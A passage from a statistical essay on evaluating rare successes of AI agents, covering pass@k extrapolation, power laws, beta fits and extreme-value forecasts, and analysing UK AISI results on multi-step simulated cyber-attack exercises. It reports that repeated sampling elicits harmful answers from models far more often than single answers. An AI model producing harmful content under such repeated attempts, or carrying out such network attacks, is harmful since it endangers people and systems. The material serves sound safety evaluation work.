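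**A progress signal.** Milestones could define the groups in a weighted ensemble, where they would not have to be necessary for success or come in a fixed order. A run that skips a milestone would stay in a lower group but would still count if it succeeded. Keeping such runs leaves fewer places for runs that have passed the milestone. In the earlier example with two stages at one in twenty, suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs and gives half the places in the second stage to runs that have passed the first. If no run can succeed without passing the first stage, the variance is about a sixth of the variance from direct counting, compared with about a tenth for the milestone estimate.

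Weighted ensemble sampling removes the bias of the milestone method by keeping these runs, but a single evaluation will most likely still leave out a rare shortcut. Suppose that 95 of the 100 runs miss the first milestone and share 50 places, so each place has a weight of 1.9%. If the run in each place has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding by a shortcut, about 95% of evaluations will include no such success. The others will overstate the shortcut's contribution at least twentyfold.

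A learned score might help identify promising runs that no milestone describes. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn such a score for subset simulation from examples with and without the event. The version that worked best on images of handwritten digits did worse on attempts to get harmful answers from a language model, so the choice of score may not carry over between tasks. An agent that has never succeeded also provides no examples of success to learn from. These could come from a stronger agent, or from the same agent with hints, much as Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents to learn about failure.

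The language-model experiments used far more samples than an agent evaluation could. If each output were an hour-long agent run, the 14,336 outputs behind one weighted-ensemble estimate would take 1.6 years of machine time, and the 38,400 outputs used to train one copy by Iterative Unalignment would take 4.4 years. Direct counting can estimate a success rate of one in a thousand to within a factor of ten after about 3,000 runs, so training the copy would take more runs than it saved. For a few hundred runs, a weighted ensemble with a few well-chosen groups looks more realistic. As with resampled milestone states, the evaluator would have to repeat the whole procedure several times to measure its error.

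## Extrapolating from repeated attempts

Rare-event sampling estimates the success rate on one task by changing how the evaluator runs or samples the model. A simpler approach is to run the model normally on many problems and record only whether each attempt succeeds. A large set usually contains some problems that the model rarely solves, and their success rates may indicate how many more problems it would solve with a hundred or a thousand times as many attempts.

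### pass@k for one problem and for a set

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a single problem with success rate p and independent attempts, it is 1 − (1−p)^k. For a set of problems, it is the average of the problems' individual pass@k values, which equals the expected share of problems the model solves within k attempts each.

From n recorded attempts with c successes, the usual estimate for one problem is

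1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record include a success. It is unbiased but is defined only for k up to n. With two successes in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@100 is 75%. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every k.

The formula 1 − (1−p)^k has to be applied to each problem before averaging across a set. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) warns that applying it to the set's average success rate gives too high an estimate. For example, if a model solves half the problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 10%. The formula then predicts that the model will solve nearly every problem within 100 attempts, but it can't solve more than half.

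### Why a set of problems follows a power law

On any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Across a set of problems, the share still unsolved after k attempts often falls much more slowly, as a power law k^−b. With b = 0.5, reducing the unsolved share tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. After k attempts, the model has solved most problems with success rates well above 1/k, so those left mostly have rates around 1/k or lower. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many problems have such tiny rates. Suppose that near zero the density of success rates is c·p^(α−1), for constants c and α. For large k, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the unsolved share is about

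∫ e^(−kp) · c·p^(α−1) dp = c·Γ(α)·k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in k requires a power-law density near zero.

They checked this on records of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of attacks on AI systems with 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with repeated attempts, while the averages across them mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which the attackers could break on every prompt within their budget. It had no group of very resistant prompts, and the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law.

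A power law therefore depends on the problem set as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it arises partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty. A few dangerous tasks chosen for their severity may not have the same spread.

### A beta distribution of success rates

The beta distribution, used earlier as a prior for a single success rate, can also describe how success rates vary over a set. With parameters α and β, the share still unsolved after k attempts has an exact formula:

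Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+k) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+k))

For large k, this falls as k^−α, a result that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also derives. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, which gives an average success rate of 10%, and compares this case with a set of problems that each have a success rate of exactly 10%.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, every rate 10% | Unsolved, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
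| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁴% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 2.1% |

One attempt per problem can't distinguish the two sets, but after 100 attempts per problem, almost every problem in one set has been solved, while about a fifth of the problems in the other remain unsolved.

Angell and colleagues found a similar effect in real models when they gave 313 harmful requests to several of them. When each model gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, Phi-4 answered 1.0% of the requests harmfully and Qwen2.5-7B 1.6%. When each model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%.

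### Predicting large k from a small budget

To predict pass@k beyond the number of attempts made, an evaluator has to fit a curve or distribution. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found faults in two common ways of doing this.

The first method is to plot pass@k against k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal variance, but the estimates for different k come from the same attempts and have different variances. A small budget may also cover only values of k too small for the power law to hold. In the paper's tests, such lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

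The second method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the measured success rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to the number of problems in each bin. Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, found that the bins put too much weight on success rates near zero, so the predicted pass@k was too low. They instead fit the beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, which also allows the number of attempts to differ between problems.

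Their sampling rule always gives the next attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far and, if several are tied, to one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems quickly stop receiving attempts, because pass@1,000 is almost the same whether a success rate is 25% or 75%. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of attempts on a problem with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1−p)^(2k−1)). This peaks at p = 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for k = 1,000.

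They tested the method on mathematics problems, programming contests and harmful requests, comparing its predictions with records of 10,000 attempts per problem. Its predictions were the closest to the measured pass@k across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. They could not separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit on these data, but a simulation does. In it, each method predicts pass@1,000 from a total of 256 attempts at 64 problems with uniformly distributed success rates. The table converts the published mean squared errors to typical errors in percentage points.

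| Fit | Equal attempts per problem | Attempts chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | 17 | 5.1 |
| Direct beta fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The simulation favours the beta model because it uses uniformly distributed success rates, and a uniform distribution is itself a beta distribution. The errors are also large relative to what an evaluator of rare successes wants to measure. With uniform success rates, only about 0.1% of problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, so an error of 0.2 percentage points is twice that share.

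In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same sampling rule with a different aim, to solve as many problems as possible on a fixed budget. Their method tries each unsolved problem once per round and drops it once it is solved. Until every problem has a success, this is equivalent to the rule of Kazdan and colleagues. The share of problems left after each round follows the power law, so the exponent can be estimated from the same attempts with almost no extra work. Meir and colleagues also applied the method to a coding agent working on real software issues, whereas most of the evidence on power laws comes from single answers.

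### Sets that agree at small k and differ in the tail

A model that fits the observed attempts well may still forecast poorly. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates, which are the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ, where p is a problem's success rate. Since (1−p)^k is a polynomial of degree k, these moments determine pass@k up to k = n but generally not beyond it. Testing more problems with the same n makes the estimates of these moments more precise but does not determine any higher moments.

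They used public records with 10,000 attempts per problem to measure how much this matters. The table shows the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts and the range of values consistent with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per problem. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems and MATH contains competition problems.

| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
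|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

The narrow ranges in the last column assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of success counts exactly, which would require infinitely many problems. For about 128 MATH problems with 16 attempts each, a simple 95% interval that makes no assumption about the distribution runs from nearly zero to 42% for the 8B model.

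A beta distribution gives a single estimate because it rules out most other ways that success rates could vary across problems. When Singh and Singh fitted one to 64 attempts per problem, it overestimated the unsolved share on the two MATH sets by 33% and 43%. On GSM8K, it predicted 0.001%, about 200 times too low. The model solved 126 of the 127 GSM8K problems more than 20% of the time and the remaining one 13 times in 10,000 attempts. That one problem accounted for essentially all the failures, and a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not reveal it. Singh and Singh used the same number of attempts for every problem, so their result does not test the rule that concentrates attempts on hard problems.

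*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives an example of two problems that are hard to tell apart after 256 attempts. One has a success rate of one in a thousand and the other one in 100,000, so the most likely result for both is no success. After 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first and 4% for the second. In Yang's experiments, a statistical model fitted to 256 attempts per problem was wrong about whether a base model or further-trained versions of it would have the higher pass@4,096.

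### Forecasts from the largest probabilities

Jones and colleagues, whose work on rare chatbot failures came up at the start, extrapolate to more prompts instead of more attempts. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model shows an unwanted behaviour, which can be far below one. They then forecast the largest such probability among many more prompts of the same kind.

The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is nearly linear in that score. The evaluator therefore fits a straight line to the ten points and extends it to higher scores.

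Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecast probability is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the maximum in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Most of the tests used the probability that the model writes one specific harmful text. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a fit to the whole distribution. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

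An outside test had worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts that a dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by median factors of 5 to 246. The errors were this large partly because the test used only 44 prompts per forecast and reported each model at the deployment size where its forecasts were worst. With 5,000 prompts and other measures, such as response length and overall toxicity, the forecasts were more often too high.

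Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to chance in the highest test scores, a tail that curves away from the fitted line, and rare kinds of prompt missing from the test set. More careful fitting can't fix the last of these. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 300 is absent from 86% of samples of 44 prompts but present in 96% of samples of 1,000.

Angell and colleagues had more success with extreme value theory on harmful requests. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, then used a 30% sample of the requests to predict the worst case among the rest.

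Such a forecast could estimate how well an agent would perform with the best of 10,000 prompts or harness settings, which matters if many users are attempting a dangerous task. The evaluator would need a non-zero success probability for at least ten of the settings tested. If the agent never succeeds, the evaluator could only use a substitute, such as the probability of a golden solution.

### One task with no successes

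A set of problems can provide evidence for a prior on success rates, which a single failed task cannot. If success rates across the set follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, then the success rates for problems the agent has attempted n times without success follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β + n. The table applies this to a task with 50 failures, using β = 4.5.

| Assumed distribution over the set | Average success rate after 50 failures | Chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts |
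|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.9% | 77% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 26% |
| Half the tasks impossible, the rest α = 0.5 | 0.2% | 17% |

These figures are much more informative than the bound of about 6% from fifty failures alone, but they depend on the assumed distribution. A beta distribution also implies that every problem can be solved with enough attempts. Kazdan and colleagues tried adding a group of impossible problems, but a finite record can't distinguish an impossible problem from one with a success rate of one in a billion.

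The calculation also treats the task as a random draw from the set. If an evaluator instead picks a task because it is unusually dangerous or difficult, its success rate may be far below that of other tasks with the same number of failures. In GSM8K, for example, the other 126 problems may be of little use for estimating the success rate on the lone hard problem.

Finally, all the pass@k forecasts assume that attempts at the same problem are independent given its success rate. Kazdan and colleagues exclude models that revise their work after seeing errors, as many agents do. As in the earlier example of a thousand attempts, the forecast would be too low if the agent learned between runs, and too high if a hidden cause affected all the runs.

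## Observation: partial progress before the first full success in cyber tests

When every run on a task fails, an evaluator can still record how far each one got. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has done this for two simulated network exercises, one with 32 steps and one with 7. The steps form a chain, so each works as a milestone. Every run starts at the beginning, so the results don't show how often agents complete a given stage when started from a prepared state. In spring 2026 agents finished both exercises for the first time, so evaluators can now compare the earlier partial progress with the later successes.

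### Results at two token budgets

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the exercises, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on the 32-step exercise rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the 7-step exercise, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

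The average rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised it by up to 59%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern for success rates on shorter tasks, where each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of those tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An end-to-end success rate therefore applies only to the model, harness and budget tested.

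The first full success came in April 2026, at 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the 32-step exercise in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at the same budget. Comparing the 22 with the earlier 9.8 would exaggerate the difference between the models, because about half of it comes from the larger budget.

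Later results were higher. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step exercise in 6 of 10 runs and the 7-step exercise in 3 of 10. Nobody had seen a model finish the 7-step exercise before. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step exercise in 3 of 10 runs.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step exercise in one of ten runs and averaged 17 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two results were 6 and 7 complete runs out of ten.

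### How little ten runs settle

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also uses ten runs per task by default. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the underlying success rate when an agent is run ten times. For three successes, the lower end of the interval is the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

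| Complete runs out of 10 | Result on the 32-step exercise | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | Kimi K3 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | Claude Mythos Preview (April); GPT-5.5 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for zero and three successes overlap from 7% to 31%. If Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview had the same success rate and produced three successes between them, all three would come from the same model 21% of the time. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its runs fails ten in a row 11% of the time. Opus 4.6 may therefore have already been able to finish the exercise, in which case the date of the first success depended partly on how many runs AISI made.

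The rise from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview is also weak evidence on its own. If both versions had the same success rate, nine total successes would split at least that unevenly 37% of the time. Only the difference between zero and six successes is hard to attribute to chance, since equal success rates would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. The 7-step exercise also supports the improvement between versions, because the newer version finished it three times and the April version never did.

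Some of the averages at 100 million tokens come from even fewer runs. For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 52%. In its work on token budgets, AISI acknowledges that its samples are large enough to show the effect of the budget but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

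### Why the average is not a success rate

The average number of completed steps only loosely limits the success rate. If a task has m steps and runs complete μ of them on average, the share of runs that finish the task can be at most μ/m, because each of those runs adds m steps to the total and each failed run adds at least zero. On a 32-step task, the success rate could be anywhere from zero to 50% if the average is 16, and up to 69% if the average is 22.

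Two invented agents show how different the same average can be:

| | Steps completed in each of ten runs | Average | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 16, 16, 17, 17, 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Agent B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 32, 32, 32, 32 | 16 | 4 |

Agent A always gets about halfway through the task. Agent B usually fails early, but it finishes whenever it gets past the seventh step. B is much more worrying for a safety evaluation, but average progress doesn't show this.

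The difficulty of a single step can determine an agent's success rate while hardly affecting the average number of steps it completes. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 32 steps except the 17th. If it passes the 17th step once in a hundred tries, it averages 14.8 steps and finishes 0.7% of its runs. If it passes that step once in a million tries, it averages 14.7 steps and finishes about seven runs in ten million. An average over ten runs would typically be off by about one step, which is too imprecise to distinguish the two cases.

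Real runs do get stuck in this way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the 32-step exercise, GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with downloadable weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI adds that the curves alone do not show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. On the 7-step exercise, the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in sections that did not test the specialised skill the exercise was meant to measure, so AISI did not conclude that the model lacked that skill.

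Steps also differ in difficulty. The best early run completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, but *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* equates this with about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need, or 43%. By those figures, an expert would average about 48 minutes on each of the last ten steps and 16 minutes on each of the first 22. (AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole exercise to 20 hours.) TechInformed, a technology news site, also notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An agent that moves from step 20 to step 22 may therefore have improved more than one that moves from step 2 to step 6.

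### Progress in the failed runs

Models with more complete runs also finish more steps on average, partly because each complete run adds 32 steps to its model's total. Excluding complete runs shows how far the failed ones got. All the results below are for ten runs with up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | Average, all runs | Complete runs | Average, failed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
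| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 | about 18 |

On average, Kimi K3's failed runs got no further than those of Opus 4.6, which never completed the task. Mythos Preview's failed runs got only about two steps further, so most of its six-step lead over Opus 4.6 came from its three successful runs. This comparison slightly understates how far Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview got, because it leaves out their best runs. Still, someone who saw only the failed runs would have had little reason to expect Mythos Preview to succeed three times in ten and Opus 4.6 not at all.

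### What the stopping points would add

AISI's charts show each model's average progress and the range between its worst and best run. A histogram of where the runs stopped would let an evaluator estimate each step's pass rate by dividing the number of runs that completed the step by the number that reached it.

For agent A, seven of the ten runs reached step 17 and three passed it. One of those three passed step 18 and then failed at step 19. An evaluator would know that the difficulty starts around step 17 but would have only one attempt at step 19 and no data on the last 13 steps. For agent B, six of the ten runs passed step 6, and four of those six passed step 7. All four then passed the remaining 25 steps, so an evaluator could focus further tests on steps 6 and 7.

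The histogram would not improve the estimate of the end-to-end success rate itself. If n₀ runs start and nᵢ of them complete step i, the product of the pass rates is

(n₁/n₀) × (n₂/n₁) × … × (n₃₂/n₃₁) = n₃₂/n₀

Everything cancels except the share of complete runs, which direct counting already gives. If no run reaches a step, its pass rate is 0/0 and the evaluator cannot estimate it. To learn about the later steps, the evaluator has to start runs there, either from prepared states or by copying runs that got far. A histogram would show which states are worth saving for this. Recording the tokens used at each step would also help distinguish a run that exhausts its budget at step 18 while still advancing from one that uses 80 million tokens on the same obstacle.

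### Forecasting the first success

Counting steps works well for comparing models that all fail. At 10 million tokens, neither GPT-4o nor Opus 4.6 had a complete run, but their averages differed by eight steps. Even if the standard deviation between runs were four steps, that gap would be about four and a half standard errors with ten runs each. If the average is still rising at the largest budget tested, that also suggests a larger budget would take the agent further.

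The record is much less useful for predicting when an agent will first finish. Before the first successes, Opus 4.6 had completed half of the 32-step exercise on average, while the newest models had completed less than a fifth of the 7-step one. The first full success on the 7-step exercise came only about a month after the first on the 32-step exercise, sooner than these fractions would suggest.

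Extending the trend in the averages would not have predicted the first success either. At 10 million tokens, the average rose by 8.1 steps over eighteen months. A straight line through the two end points reaches 32 steps in 2030, and a curve with a constant doubling time reaches it in early 2027. The first success came in April 2026, though with ten times the token budget. An average of 32 is also the wrong target, because it means that every run finishes. An evaluator would have to choose a lower average as the sign of a first success, and there is no consistent one in the results. Kimi K3 finished once with an average of 17, and Opus 4.6 never finished with an average of 16.

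A forecasting method is calibrated if events it rates as 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Checking this requires advance forecasts for many tasks, but AISI has published step counts from before the first success for only two exercises. AISI does not claim to make such forecasts, and it wrote in its May update that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

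On a newer and harder exercise, results went from no successes to success in every completed run, with no intermediate stage observed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. These counts put both later models' success rates above about 70% at 95% confidence. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the exercise "to hold for a lot longer".

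Those rates are harder to interpret because a misconfiguration gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. It also reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the older model's true success rate may not have been close to zero. AISI had no step counts from earlier models on this exercise, so its surprise does not count against forecasts based on partial progress. But if success rates can rise this fast between models, an evaluator may never get to test a model whose success rate is one in a hundred, and a model's failure in every attempt is weak evidence that the next model will fail too.
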